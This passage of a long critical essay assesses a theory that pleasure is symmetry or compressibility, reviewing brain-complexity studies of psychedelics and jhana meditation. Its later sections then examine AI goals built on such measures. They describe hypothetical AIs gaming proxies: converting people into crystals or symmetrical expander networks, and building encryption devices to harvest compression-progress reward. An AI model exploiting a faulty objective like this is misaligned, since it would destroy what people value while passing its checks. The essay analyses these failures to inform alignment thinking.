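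Comparisons between musicians and other people are similarly mixed. *Music and awe* reports that in Witek, Matthews and colleagues' *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords of varying complexity*, non-musicians liked simple chords best, while musicians tended to prefer more complex ones. That fits the idea that trained listeners can find regularities others miss. But in Gold and colleagues' first study, more musically sophisticated listeners had a stronger preference for predictable melodies.

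None of these experiments measured compression progress directly. Average surprise is the number of bits a listener needs for each note, and progress is how much that number falls. Suppose a listener can pick up the pattern in one melody, so it takes four bits a note in the first half and two in the second, while another melody takes three throughout. Both average three bits a note, so the analyses of Gold and colleagues would treat them as equally surprising. IDyOM learns as a piece goes on, so researchers could use it to find many such pairs. If people enjoyed the first kind of melody more, and enjoyed it most while the number of bits was falling, that would be much better evidence for compression progress than another inverted U.

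## Whether pleasant brain states are more compressible

Nobody can yet measure the symmetry of an experience, but researchers can record brain activity. Johnson uses the symmetry theory to predict that more pleasant brain states will be more compressible, as long as the degree of consciousness stays the same. He reasons that symmetry makes things compressible, and he assumes that a symmetrical experience goes with symmetrical brain activity.

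The condition about consciousness matters because brain signals also become more compressible when people lose consciousness. *Ketamine and sleep modulate neural complexity dynamics in cats* reports this under anaesthesia and in non-REM sleep. In REM sleep, when vivid dreams are common, signals are more compressible than in waking but less so than in non-REM sleep. Without the condition, Johnson's prediction would imply that a patient under anaesthetic feels better than someone enjoying dinner with friends.

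It is hard to hold consciousness constant, though, because researchers have no agreed scale for it and often use compressibility as a rough one. If we chose recordings that were equally compressible, there would be no differences in compressibility left to compare with people's feelings. The simplest alternative is to study people who are awake throughout and assume they are about equally conscious.

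### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Most of these studies use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns in a string of digits. In one common version, we go through the string from left to right and cut it into pieces, making each piece as short as possible without repeating an earlier one. Take the string 0101010101010101. The first piece is 0 and the second is 1. The next digit is 0, which is already a piece, so we add another digit and get 01. The piece after that can't be 0 or 01, so it is 010. The table compares the result with that for a less regular string, which also has eight ones:

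| String | Pieces | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, 01, 010, 10, 101, 0101 | 7 |
| 1001110010010110 | 1, 0, 01, 11, 00, 10, 010, 110 | 8 |

The counts are close because both strings have to start with short pieces. But the pieces of a regular string keep getting longer, so the gap grows as the strings get longer. With 1,200 digits, the alternating string has about 70 pieces and a random string has about 200.

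The Lempel-Ziv method only finds runs of digits that recur. It can't detect the rule behind the digits of pi or the symmetry of a string whose second half mirrors its first. A brain signal could therefore have high Lempel-Ziv complexity and still follow a simple rule or have a symmetry.

### Turning a brain recording into digits

Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity*, applied the measure to magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. They estimated the activity at 90 places in the brain and divided the recordings into two-second segments, each with 1,200 readings per place. They replaced each reading with 1 if the strength of the signal was above its average and with 0 if it wasn't, and then counted the pieces. They divided this count by the count for the same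 digits in random order, which gives a score between 0 and 1. A lower score means a more compressible signal.

The score depends heavily on which frequencies the signal contains. A slow wave stays above its average for a long time and then below it for just as long, so it produces long runs of ones and zeros, which compress well. Filtering out fast activity therefore tends to lower the score. Schartner and colleagues removed everything above 30 cycles a second because muscles in the head also produce fast activity, which is easy to mistake for brain activity. But this kind of filter can also remove a real effect. *Neural Correlates of the Shamanic State of Consciousness* calculated complexity separately for each frequency range and found that shamanic practitioners had lower complexity only in the gamma range, which is mostly above 30 cycles a second.

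Dividing by the score for randomly ordered digits doesn't solve this problem, so Schartner and colleagues added a second control, using artificial signals that matched the real ones in strength at each frequency but had random timing. Suppose a drug raises the count from 100 to 120. If the artificial signals give 125 without the drug and 160 with it, the ratio of real to artificial falls from 0.80 to 0.75, and the change in frequencies could explain the whole increase. If they instead give 125 and 130, the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.92, so at least part of the increase must come from something else.

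### Psychedelics

Schartner and colleagues compared people's brain activity after a drug and after a placebo. By the main measure, which corrected for frequencies in this way, complexity was higher on the drug for 14 of the 15 people who took LSD, all 19 who took ketamine and 12 of the 14 who took psilocybin. The group-level increase was statistically significant for LSD and ketamine but not for psilocybin.

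Later studies mostly agree. *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy* counts five studies that found higher Lempel-Ziv complexity on psychedelics, one using MEG and four using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. Brain scans that measure blood flow give less consistent results. One earlier study found an increase in spatial complexity after LSD but not after psilocybin.

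The same drug can make one person blissful and another terrified, so whether these results count against Johnson's prediction depends on how the participants felt. Schartner and colleagues asked them to rate 14 statements about the experience and used the average as a measure of its intensity. For ketamine and psilocybin, people with more intense experiences tended to have larger increases in complexity, with correlations above 0.5. However, agreeing with either "I felt a profound inner peace" or "I feared losing control of my mind" raised the average, so we can't tell from these correlations whether complexity goes with feeling good.

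The results for single statements don't suggest a link with pleasure either. Under ketamine, complexity correlated strongly with a vivid imagination and a sense that the self was disintegrating. Under psilocybin, it correlated strongly with a distorted sense of space and loss of self. The closest measure to a pleasure rating may be how high people on ketamine said they felt while in the scanner, and complexity didn't correlate strongly with it. All these correlations are uncertain, because the researchers calculated many of them and had only 14 people. With a sample that small, a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

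Drug studies may offer a way to hold consciousness constant. The perturbational complexity index measures how varied the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is, and distinguishes waking from sleep and anaesthesia well. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* found no significant change in this index under psilocybin. Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020) gave ketamine to ten volunteers and found that their ongoing brain activity became more complex but their responses to pulses did not (*Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*).

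If we take the index as our measure of consciousness, these volunteers were about as conscious as usual, but their brain signals were less compressible. Johnson's prediction then implies that they felt worse than usual. A direct test would compare pleasant and unpleasant experiences on the same drug, matched for intensity.

### Separating valence from arousal

Arousal can be high in both good and bad moods. In his QRI talk, Gómez-Emilsson says that valence and arousal together account for about 60 per cent of the variation in what emotional words convey. He gives excitement, anxiety, serenity and depression as examples of the four combinations. If brain signals become more complex when people are more aroused, we would expect a different pattern from the one Johnson predicts:

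| State | Arousal | Valence | Complexity, if it rises with arousal | Complexity, on Johnson's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | high | pleasant | high | low |
| Anxiety | high | unpleasant | high | high |
| Serenity | low | pleasant | low | low |
| Depression | low | unpleasant | low | high |

An experiment that made some people calm and others anxious could not distinguish between these two explanations, because both predict lower complexity in the calm group. Comparing excitement with anxiety, or serenity with a low mood, would be better. Depressed patients are difficult to use for this because many take medication or sleep badly, and either can affect brain activity. A researcher could avoid some of these problems by recording the same people several times a day and comparing each person's good hours with their bad ones. Schartner and colleagues similarly recommend collecting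 several reports during a drug experience, because a single rating afterwards combines hours of changing feelings into one score.

Gómez-Emilsson thinks some terrible experiences are nearly symmetrical too, which complicates tests involving pain. In his version of the theory, high complexity should go with feeling neutral, while low complexity could go with either bliss or agony. Suppose a person's complexity is 0.4 in agony, 0.6 when feeling neutral and 0.4 in bliss. The correlation between complexity and pleasantness is then zero, even though the recordings fit his version. A study of pain could therefore refute Johnson's original prediction without refuting Gómez-Emilsson's.

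### Recordings of jhana

Jhana should be an easier case for the theory, because meditators describe it as very pleasant and very simple. The practitioners interviewed for *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release* described growing joy and deep calm as they concentrated on the breath. One said the quick movement of thoughts and images disappears when he enters jhana. QRI expects such states to look symmetrical in many kinds of recording, including heart rate and breathing.

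In *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality*, Mago, Brahinsky and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from ten meditators during the last four days of a ten-day silent retreat. The meditators had practised for an average of 8,820 hours. In some sessions they entered jhana, and in others they paid attention to their breathing without becoming absorbed in it.

Brain complexity was 0.53 standard deviations higher in jhana (p = 0.004, uncorrected for the number of measures), and the difference was significant at 28 of the 32 electrodes. Two other measures of irregularity rose by about 0.6 standard deviations. Johnson's prediction implies lower complexity in jhana, assuming that jhana was the more pleasant state. The practitioners' breathing became slower but less compressible in jhana. Mago and colleagues had predicted the rise in brain complexity before collecting the data,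 because they think deep absorption brings the brain closer to a balance between order and chaos.

Patterns of brain activity that started out similar grew apart more slowly in jhana, by 0.63 standard deviations. A symmetry theorist could cite this kind of stability in the theory's favour. But the measure had a correlation of −0.95 with Lempel-Ziv complexity, so the two may simply reflect the same change in the signal. If they do, the stability isn't separate evidence of order.

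The higher scores also may not mean that the brain itself became more complex. The recordings contained relatively more fast activity in jhana, which would raise Lempel-Ziv complexity by itself, and the researchers adjusted the scores for the length of the signal but not for its mix of frequencies. Some of the fast activity could have come from muscles, since they kept frequencies up to 40 cycles a second and removed interference by inspecting the recordings by eye. The ratings they report measure how far sensations faded and how stable the meditation was, not how pleasant it felt.

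The evidence about pleasure comes from one meditator with over 23,000 hours of practice, studied in *Multimodal neurophenomenology of advanced concentration absorption meditation* (Chowdhury, Bianciardi and colleagues, 2025). Lempel-Ziv complexity was higher in jhana than during control tasks, and Chowdhury and colleagues list it among the measures that correlated with bliss. This is the opposite of what Johnson predicts. However, bliss probably increased along with concentration and the fading of sensations, so any of these could explain the correlation, and other meditators may differ.

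Studies of other kinds of meditation also mostly find increases in complexity. *Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics* reports that expert Buddhist monks had more complex brain signals during both samatha (focusing attention on one thing) and vipassana (observing whatever arises) than at rest. *Mindfulness meditation styles differently modulate source-level MEG microstate dynamics and complexity* found that sequences of brain states were most compressible at rest, less so during focused attention and least so during open observation.

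But *EEG-Based Characterization of Samatha and Vipassana Meditation States* (2026) found lower entropy in samatha than at rest in every region of the scalp, and no significant difference for vipassana. It used wavelet entropy rather than Lempel-Ziv complexity, which may partly explain the disagreement. *Contrasting Electroencephalography-Derived Entropy and Neural Oscillations With Highly Skilled Meditators* (Young, Arterberry and Martin, 2021) did use Lempel-Ziv complexity to compare six styles of meditation with mind-wandering, and Mago and colleagues list the result as a decrease.

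*Meditation and complexity* (Atad, Mediano and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, concludes that brain activity is usually more complex during meditation than during rest or mind-wandering, but that regular practice lowers its complexity outside meditation. The second finding would fit Johnson's view if regular meditators feel better in daily life because of their practice. But their brain activity may be less complex just because they are calmer or their minds wander less.

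Gómez-Emilsson cites a different EEG study of jhana, *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption*, which describes slow waves and rhythmic bursts like those of a seizure. These rhythms are regular, so they fit the symmetry theory better than the rise in Lempel-Ziv complexity does. But the researchers chose not to rely mainly on what the meditators thought they were experiencing, because none of the meditators would have claimed complete mastery of jhana and an earlier pilot study had found no clear signature for each jhana in the meditators' reports. The recordings show that unusual rhythms occur in this kind of meditation, but they don't show that people feel best when the rhythms are most regular.

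*The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* is the first high-resolution scanning study of jhana in a group of people, and its method is closer to QRI's own. It found that the brain's large-scale harmonics changed across eight successive states, and that measures of brain activity were closely related to equanimity. But harmonics can change in strength without becoming more consonant. QRI could use its consonance score to check whether they did, and *Electroencephalogram recordings in Jhana states* (Fabus, Zerfas and colleagues, 2026) provides an open dataset that might allow a similar test with EEG. The test would be most convincing if QRI fixed the score before looking at the data.

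### Whether a simple experience needs a simple signal

Mago and colleagues' jhana results raise a more basic problem. Meditators reported that their sensations faded more in jhana, yet their brains' electrical signals became less compressible. If both the reports and the measurements are right, an experience can become simpler while the brain signal becomes more complicated.

One possible reason is that much brain activity never enters experience. After each silent session, the meditators stayed in their deepest state while the researchers played sequences of vowels with an occasional unexpected ending. The response to these endings did not differ significantly between jhana and ordinary attention to the breath in the planned tests at one electrode, but it was stronger in jhana when averaged over four electrodes (p = 0.037). The meditators' brains were apparently still processing sounds in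 detail while their experience of the senses was fading.

In nirodha samapatti, another advanced meditative state, meditators report that perception and feeling stop completely. Shinozuka and Sacchet recorded three people in this state and found no significant difference in Lempel-Ziv complexity from control tasks, though three people are too few to rule one out. If the result holds up and the meditators really were unconscious, then Lempel-Ziv complexity can fail to show even whether someone is conscious.

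The structure of a signal can also differ from the structure of what it represents. If we record a metronome and encrypt the file, the sound is regular, but the encrypted file looks random and hardly compresses. Brains presumably don't encrypt experiences, but we don't know how they encode them. Johnson's prediction depends on his assumption that symmetry carries over from the experience to the recording. If jhana is as pleasant as meditators say and its signals are less compressible, either this assumption or the theory is wrong.

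Johnson could reply that jhana makes people more conscious, and that its signals are more compressible than those of other equally conscious states. This may be true, but we would need an independent measure of consciousness to test it. Compressibility is a useful sign of whether someone is anaesthetised, and perhaps of how intense a drug experience is. The recordings give little support to the claim that compressibility rises with pleasure, and the jhana recordings are some evidence against it.

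### The proposed stimulation tests

Johnson also proposes tests that don't depend on measuring compressibility. Researchers would impose a pattern on the nervous system and ask people how it feels. He had not run either of the two main tests when he proposed them in 2016. He said the first, magnetic stimulation of the thalamus, might need custom hardware and was well outside his budget.

The harmonic version of this test combines 13 frequencies of up to 148 cycles a second. The mistuned version shifts each frequency slightly, for example from 48 to 48.05 and from 96 to 95.94. The harmonic pattern repeats every second, and the mistuned one every 100 seconds. But after one second, no component has drifted by more than 0.07 of a cycle, so the two patterns are nearly identical at first.

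If the brain responds to rhythms as the ear responds to notes, this shift is too small, because Johnson's mistuned rhythms beat even more slowly than a fifth on the piano. For example, twice 48.05 Hz is 96.1 Hz, which drifts in and out of step with 95.94 Hz about once every six seconds. A theory that attributes dissonance to fast beating would therefore predict little difference between his two versions. Researchers should also test larger shifts, so that a failure would count against more than one theory of dissonance.

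The pulses also probably couldn't reach their target. The thalamus is near the middle of the head, and the magnetic field from a coil gets weaker with distance. Pulses strong enough to affect the thalamus directly would affect the surface of the brain more. Researchers could stimulate a part of the surface connected to the thalamus, but they couldn't assume the exact pattern would arrive there. They might be able to test the idea more directly in patients who already have electrodes in the thalamus to treat a tremor, if it were safe for them.

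The second test uses the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to organs such as the heart and has a branch close to the skin of the ear, where it is much easier to reach. Johnson had in mind a consumer device that stimulates the nerve through the left ear canal in time with music. He predicts that people will feel best when they hear harmonious music with matching stimulation. The same music should feel less good with a simple unmatched pattern of stimulation or one that matches different music, and worse still with a dissonant pattern. Dissonant noise with dissonant stimulation should feel awful.

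The last of these predictions is weak evidence for the theory, because dissonant noise is unpleasant without any stimulation. The others are better, since the music stays the same and only the stimulation changes. But matching stimulation might also feel better because, according to the manufacturer, the music masks any discomfort from the electrical pulses. Matching pulses are also easier to predict, so theories of prediction error could explain the same result. To separate these explanations, researchers could make the pulses too weak to feel, or repeat a consonant and a dissonant pattern until people could predict both equally well. If people still preferred the consonant pattern, neither masking nor prediction would easily explain why.

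## What maximising a simple measure of valence would produce

Anyone who had an exact formula for pleasure could give it to a powerful AI as a goal. Johnson has argued that such a formula would make AI safer. His critics think that an AI following it could destroy almost everything people care about, and possibly pleasure as well.

### The case for a formula

The designers of a powerful AI have to choose a goal for it and then build that goal in. In 2015 Johnson argued that an exact definition of pleasure could make both tasks much simpler, provided that pleasure is an important part of what people value or should value. Programmers can't write down what a good life is, but they could specify pleasure if it were defined as a mathematical property.

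One alternative is to have an AI infer human values from people's behaviour. In passages of his book that QRI quotes, Johnson warns that such a system could generalise wrongly from that behaviour, and that human values are vague and inconsistent. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Reflective Processes* expresses a similar hope that valence could provide a target a computer can read, if it is an intrinsic property of reality.

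Johnson also suggested using such a measure without maximising it. Before an AI carried out a plan, people could ask how much pleasure would be left in the world afterwards, and treat a large drop as a warning. They could also check whether an AI system was suffering, and switch it off if it was.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, replied in an online discussion that most people would reject a future that contained pleasure but nothing else they valued. An AI would therefore need some way to take on other values, for example by deferring to human philosophers. She argued that if this method worked for fairness or friendship, it should work for pleasure too, so nobody would need a formula for pleasure in advance.

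Johnson agreed that humans should stay in charge of the future, but he doubted that their ethical theories were good enough. For example, some people argue that cows suffer more than humans because they have little intellect to dull their feelings. Others argue that cows suffer much less because consciousness requires the kind of mind that language makes possible. Johnson found both arguments plausible and saw no good way to choose between them. An AI that deferred to philosophers on this question would get no clear answer.

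Taylor replied that a century under the wrong moral theory could be very bad, but people could still correct the mistake if they kept control. This makes getting the formula right less urgent, though Johnson worried that an AI might inherit its creators' mistaken ideas about consciousness and have trouble revising them.

They also disagreed about using pleasure as a check on an AI's plans. Taylor compared it to asking how many humans will exist, or where the stock market will close. Such numbers can show that something has gone wrong, but they can be manipulated. Johnson answered that the amount of horrific suffering in a possible future is a much better guide than share prices to whether we should want that future. He is right if the measure of suffering is accurate. But an AI that searches through thousands of plans for one that passes the check may find one that passes because the check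 is faulty.

### Why a good proxy can fail at its maximum

Suppose researchers invent a regularity score for physical systems, from 0 to 100. They test it on thousands of people and find that happier people always score higher. Then they try it on a crystal:

| | How it feels, from −10 to 10 | Regularity score |
|---|---|---|
| Person in severe pain | −8 | 30 |
| Contented person | 5 | 40 |
| Uniform crystal | no feeling at all | 99 |

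The score ranks the two people correctly. An AI that could raise the score only by giving people medicine or playing them music would make them happier. But an AI that could rearrange matter freely would get a much higher score by turning both people into crystals.

Regularity may go with pleasure in brains for reasons that don't apply to crystals. Testing more people couldn't have revealed this, because they all have living brains. A more powerful AI makes the problem worse, because it can consider stranger arrangements of matter and will choose whichever scores highest, even if the score doesn't reflect pleasure.

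Smiles have the same weakness as a measure of pleasure. Activity in the cheek muscle was a reasonable sign of mild pleasure when students looked at line drawings. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, describes an AI that fills the universe with molecular smiley-faces in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He adds that intelligence alone would not prevent this. An AI could know that the faces feel nothing and still make them, because its goal concerns only faces. Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, thinks most of the final goals we could give an AI allow "perverse instantiations", which satisfy the goal as stated but defeat its purpose.

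The curious agents with a television in their maze did something similar on a small scale. Their designers wanted them to explore, but the agents could get plenty of reward from the unpredictable screen without exploring.

### The most symmetrical thing an AI could make

Taylor's objection that a uniform rock would count as happy is stronger here than it was against Johnson's hypothesis. Nobody can calculate the mathematical object that matches an experience, so an AI's designers would have to use something they could measure, such as the symmetry of a physical system. A flawless cubic grain of salt can have 48 symmetries, while a human brain probably has only the trivial one.

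Johnson noticed a related problem with his own hypothesis. If we combine it with integrated information theory and maximise symmetry, Φ falls very rapidly, because a perfectly symmetrical system lacks the complexity that integrated information requires. He thought this fitted the way time seems compressed during flow and other pleasant experiences. A small loss of consciousness might be worth accepting for great pleasure, but if Φ measures consciousness, the most symmetrical state may not be conscious at all.

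This would be a problem even if the symmetry theory were true, because it doesn't follow from symmetrical experiences being pleasant that every symmetrical thing has an experience. Gómez-Emilsson's account of cessations in deep meditation suggests a similar risk for humans, since an AI that kept simplifying someone's experience to make it better could end up removing it.

### Whether requiring consciousness repairs the measure

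The obvious fix is to make the AI count consciousness as well. Johnson already controls for consciousness in his proposed test of compressibility, and his book suggests that the moral significance of a system's happiness or suffering is the product of its valence, intensity and consciousness. If we ignore intensity and give each person in our example a consciousness of 1 and the crystal 0, the contented person scores 40 and the crystal scores 0.

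The repair therefore deals with rocks. What an AI would make instead depends on how quickly consciousness falls as symmetry rises. Let $s$ be the symmetry of a mind, from 0 to 1. If consciousness falls steadily, as $1-s$, the score is $s(1-s)$. If it falls much faster, as $(1-s)^3$, the score is $s(1-s)^3$:

| Symmetry | Score if consciousness falls steadily | Score if it falls fast |
|---|---|---|
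| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the best mind has half the maximum possible symmetry, and in the second only a quarter. If Johnson is right that Φ falls very rapidly, the AI would make minds that were fairly alert but only mildly happy. That would be much better than a universe of crystals, though nobody knows the shape of the curve.

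But any measure of consciousness that we gave the AI would be another proxy. Aaronson rejects Φ as a measure of consciousness in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, and his counterexample shows what an AI might build. In an expander graph, each point has only a few links, but dividing the network into two large parts always breaks many links, which helps to explain why Φ can be so high.

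Expanders can also be very symmetrical. Mathematicians can build them so that every point has the same position in the network as every other, which gives an expander with a million points at least a million symmetries. Suppose such an expander scores 90 for symmetry and 50 for consciousness, on the scale where a person scores 1. Its total is 90 × 50 = 4,500, compared with 40 for the contented person, so the AI would replace people with expanders.

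A committed supporter of integrated information theory could accept that these networks are conscious, and a supporter of the symmetry theory could add that they are blissful. Someone who held both views would have no reason to call this a failure, but everyone else would think the AI had exploited two faulty measures.

A correct theory of consciousness would solve this problem, because whatever the AI made would then be conscious, but it would not correct a mistake about valence. Suppose a mind needs a little irregularity to be conscious. The most compressible conscious minds might then resemble Gómez-Emilsson's lattice with a few faults, in which case an AI that maximised compressibility would fill the world with agony. That would be worse than the unfeeling crystals it would have made if it had not been required to make conscious minds.

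This might also be hard to detect. Johnson allows that a change to the brain's physical state could alter what someone feels without altering what they report. If so, people with altered brains might sincerely report bliss while suffering.

Another participant in the discussion with Johnson made a similar point about artificial agents. He imagined a program that smiles, seeks rewards, protects its injured limbs and takes painkillers. A programmer could make it seek states with more symmetry or with less, and reversing the sign of its rewards would not reliably change how symmetrical it was. Johnson replied that it would take extraordinary effort for evolution to produce a creature that sought suffering, and that building one would be far harder than building a normal agent. He also thought that a program on an ordinary computer would have little experience. But he accepted that valence and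 behaviour are not directly linked and usually go together because of evolution and similar pressures. A powerful AI could make the extraordinary effort required to separate them, so we couldn't rely on the behaviour of its creations to show how they felt.

### Compression progress and the encrypted zeros

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best goal for an AI. He expected an AI with this goal to do science and make art. Science does help an AI make compression progress, as in the harbour example.

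Yudkowsky was in the audience and suggested a much better way to meet the goal. He retells the exchange in a Stanford talk, which MIRI published as MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016). The AI could build a device that encrypts very regular data and later reveals the key. It might work like this:

1. The device chooses a random key of 128 bits and hides it from the AI.
2. It uses the key to encrypt a million zeros. The result looks like a million coin flips.
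3. The AI records the result. It can't find a pattern, so the record takes a million bits.
4. The device reveals the key. The AI can now describe the record as "a million zeros, encrypted with this key", which takes perhaps 200 bits.

The AI has saved 999,800 bits, while the woman who studied the harbour saved 700 through two real discoveries. The device can then choose a new key and start again, and the AI can build as many devices as it has materials for.

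The AI knows from the start that the device is encrypting zeros, but it can't shorten the record without the key, which it needs to specify which of the possible results it received. There are $2^{128}$ keys, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The record has low Kolmogorov complexity throughout, because a short description exists even while the AI can't find it. When the device reveals the key, the AI can shorten the record and is rewarded for doing so.

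The trick works because the AI isn't penalised when the million new bits arrive. If growth in its records counted against it, as rising free energy does in Joffily and Coricelli's definition of valence, each round would leave it about 200 bits worse off, and it would have no reason to build the device. Because Schmidhuber's rule has no such penalty, a learner can go on enjoying discoveries for ever, but an AI can also go on collecting keys.

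Refusing to count any data that the AI caused would remove much of its reason to do science, because scientists cause their own data whenever they run an experiment. Penalising the AI for using time and energy would not help much, because encryption takes little of either compared with research.

The device doesn't show that discovery lacks value. People who admire science don't usually think its value lies in the number of bits it saves. The device saves an enormous number of bits, but the AI learns nothing except numbers that the device made up.

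The example is weaker evidence against compression progress as a theory of human pleasure. A person watching the device would probably be bored within minutes, but the theory also predicts little pleasure in this case. People register a screen of random digits as "random digits" and forget the details, so they would save few bits when the key arrived. A fairer test would give people a series of puzzles short enough to remember, such as scrambled sentences, and tell them each answer. If the answers stopped being enjoyable while still saving as many bits each time, that would count against the theory.

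The New Atlantis, a magazine that covered the summit, objected to Schmidhuber's talk for a different reason. It argued that he had presented one part of intelligence as nearly all of it. Compression progress is even narrower as a goal for an AI. Even without the encrypting device, an AI whose only goal was to shorten its records would have no reason to keep people fed unless doing so gave it more to compress.

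### Wrong about pleasure, or right about pleasure and wrong about value

These examples involve two different mistakes. If an AI turns everyone into crystals and crystals feel nothing, the measure did not track valence. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters has as much reason to object as anyone else, because the AI has destroyed all the pleasure in the world.

Now suppose the formula is correct, and the AI fills the universe with identical minds that feel perfect bliss and never learn anything, make anything or know one another. Most people would probably still regard the result as a disaster, because they think other things matter besides pleasure.

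A hedonist can answer that the missing things were only good because they made lives pleasant. We may recoil from this universe because we imagine being bored there, but boredom is unpleasant, and these minds are never bored. That is a good reply to the objection that the minds are missing out on fun. It won't persuade someone who values friendship or knowledge for its own sake, and the symmetry theory can't settle that dispute, because it is about what makes experiences pleasant, not what makes them valuable.

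Even a hedonist should hesitate to start the conversion. Suppose the present world is worth 1, and a converted universe would be worth 1,000 if the formula is right and 0 if it is wrong. Converting everything then has a higher expected value than keeping the present world if the chance that the formula is right exceeds one in a thousand. But the conversion may be irreversible, and another century of research might settle whether the formula is right. If it could, a hedonist could wait and avoid destroying the present world for nothing if the formula turns out to be wrong. The universe will last so long that a century's delay would lose almost nothing if the formula is right.

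Johnson does not recommend the conversion either. He conceded that his 2015 argument was ambiguous, and said in the discussion with Taylor that he wouldn't advocate strictly hedonic values. Taylor later reviewed Johnson's book and still took his aim to be filling the universe with pleasure. Johnson replied that the book makes no such claim, that he had moved away from hedonic utilitarianism as a practical ethics, and that he now believed in virtue ethics. He said his main aim in the research is knowledge. His position is consistent, but if the formula turned out to be right, other people could still use it as a goal.

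### The danger of a formula for suffering

Someone who knows exactly what makes an experience good may also be able to work out how to make one terrible. Johnson left the negative side of his theory undeveloped for this reason. In his 2015 list of benefits, he also warned that irresponsible use of the research could lead to mass emotional manipulation and totalitarianism.

Taylor raises a more general problem. If you write down precisely what you value, an enemy can read it and learn how to produce the opposite. Suppose two countries are in conflict and one is known to care about suffering wherever it occurs. The other could threaten to run a billion suffering minds on its computers unless it got its way. To make that threat, it would have to know how to create such minds and that the first country cares about them. Taylor notes that conflict gives people a reason to hide what they value.

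Keeping half the theory secret may offer some protection if Johnson's version is correct. On his account, an experience with no symmetry is neutral, so minimising the formula for pleasure would produce indifference. Producing suffering would require his unpublished definition of antisymmetry. But if Gómez-Emilsson is right, the published half is enough, because a torturer would only have to build a nearly perfect lattice and add a few faults. Someone trying to create bliss could even do this by accident.

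People can already hurt one another without a formula for valence, so the added danger is mainly that someone could cause suffering on a larger scale or in unfamiliar kinds of mind. The formula would also help most in these cases. A person in pain can usually complain, but a simulated mind might have no way to, and its creators could run it millions of times without realising that it suffered. A reliable test for suffering would let them find out and stop. A measure used as a test would also be harder to fool than one used as a goal or to check plans, as long as nobody trained the systems to pass it.

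## Whether complexity would be a better target

A universe of perfect crystals would be lifeless and dull, so perhaps an AI should aim for complexity instead. In her review of Johnson's book, Taylor says she values interestingness, which she thinks is more like complexity than simplicity, so complexity seems to her the better proxy for value. Her claim is about value in general, not just valence. It fits many ordinary comparisons, such as that between a rainforest and a car park. The rainforest is more complex, and most people would be sorrier to lose it.

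Taylor concedes that people can go too far in equating complexity with morality, and cites Yudkowsky's *Say Not "Complexity"* (2007), an essay about designing AI. Yudkowsky had asked a future colleague how an AI might work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the colleague answered that it would need "complexity". Yudkowsky objected that the word sounded like an explanation but wasn't one, and that complexity should never be a goal in itself. The advice also applies to morality, because calling a good future "complex" doesn't tell us which complex futures are good.

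A comment in the online debate *Complexity based moral values* compares complexity in morality to consistency in belief. If all your beliefs are true, they are consistent, but you could make your beliefs consistent and still be wrong about everything. Similarly, a good future would probably be complex, but an AI could make the future complex without making it good.

### Why the most complex thing is noise

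If "complexity" means Kolmogorov complexity, an AI that maximised it would turn everything into noise. *Complexity in the Universe* (Bennett, 1994) argues that this quantity is best understood as a measure of randomness. An organised object contains less information than a random string of the same length, because the need to work limits how its parts can vary. If an AI replaced every letter of an animal's genome with a random one, the genome would take more bits to describe, but no animal could grow from it.

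Taylor claims only that complexity is a better proxy than simplicity, not that anyone should maximise it. She may be right about the places and lives that exist now. But neither proxy is useful at the extremes, because maximising simplicity would lead to crystals and maximising complexity would lead to static.

Bennett considers measuring complexity by the number of bits that distant parts of an object have in common, which noise alone doesn't raise. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal contain the same genome, so they share at least a hundred million bits. But this measure is too easy to raise. If you smash a piece of glass with a hammer, the random surfaces of the fragments fit together, so they share a lot of information too. An AI could also raise the measure by copying random DNA and stirring it.

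### Logical depth

Bennett prefers a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on the number of steps.

| Object | Shortest description | Time needed to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal | short: a small pattern and an instruction to repeat it | short |
| Noise | long: the noise itself, written out in full | short |
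| Fossil | in between | very long |

Crystals and noise are shallow because a computer can produce either almost as fast as it can print. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the result of a long evolution. An old rock can still be shallow if little happened to it, since a computer could simulate its history quickly.

The exact definition doesn't depend on the shortest program alone, because a program a few bits longer might run a million times faster. Bennett instead imagines a computer running random programs, as if a monkey were typing them in ones and zeros. Short programs then count for more, because the monkey is more likely to type them. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the computer outputs $x$ and halts, and $P_t(x)$ the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. The object $x$ is $t$-deep, with $b$ bits of confidence, if

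$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}.$$

For $b = 10$, this means that fast programs account for less than 1/1,024 of the probability of producing $x$.

Depth is attractive as a target because no quick process can reliably turn a shallow object into a deep one, so an AI couldn't get a high score just by smashing things. In *Universal ethics*, Delahaye and Vidal base a whole ethics on depth. They think that objects with a long computational history are valuable in themselves, and that we should preserve and increase such organised complexity.

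But *Measuring Complexity* objects that depth measures how much work it took to produce something, not how valuable it is. The second million digits of pi may be deep, although nobody has proved it, and few people would care if they were lost. A simpler tool is usually better if it works equally well.

### Depth as a goal for an AI

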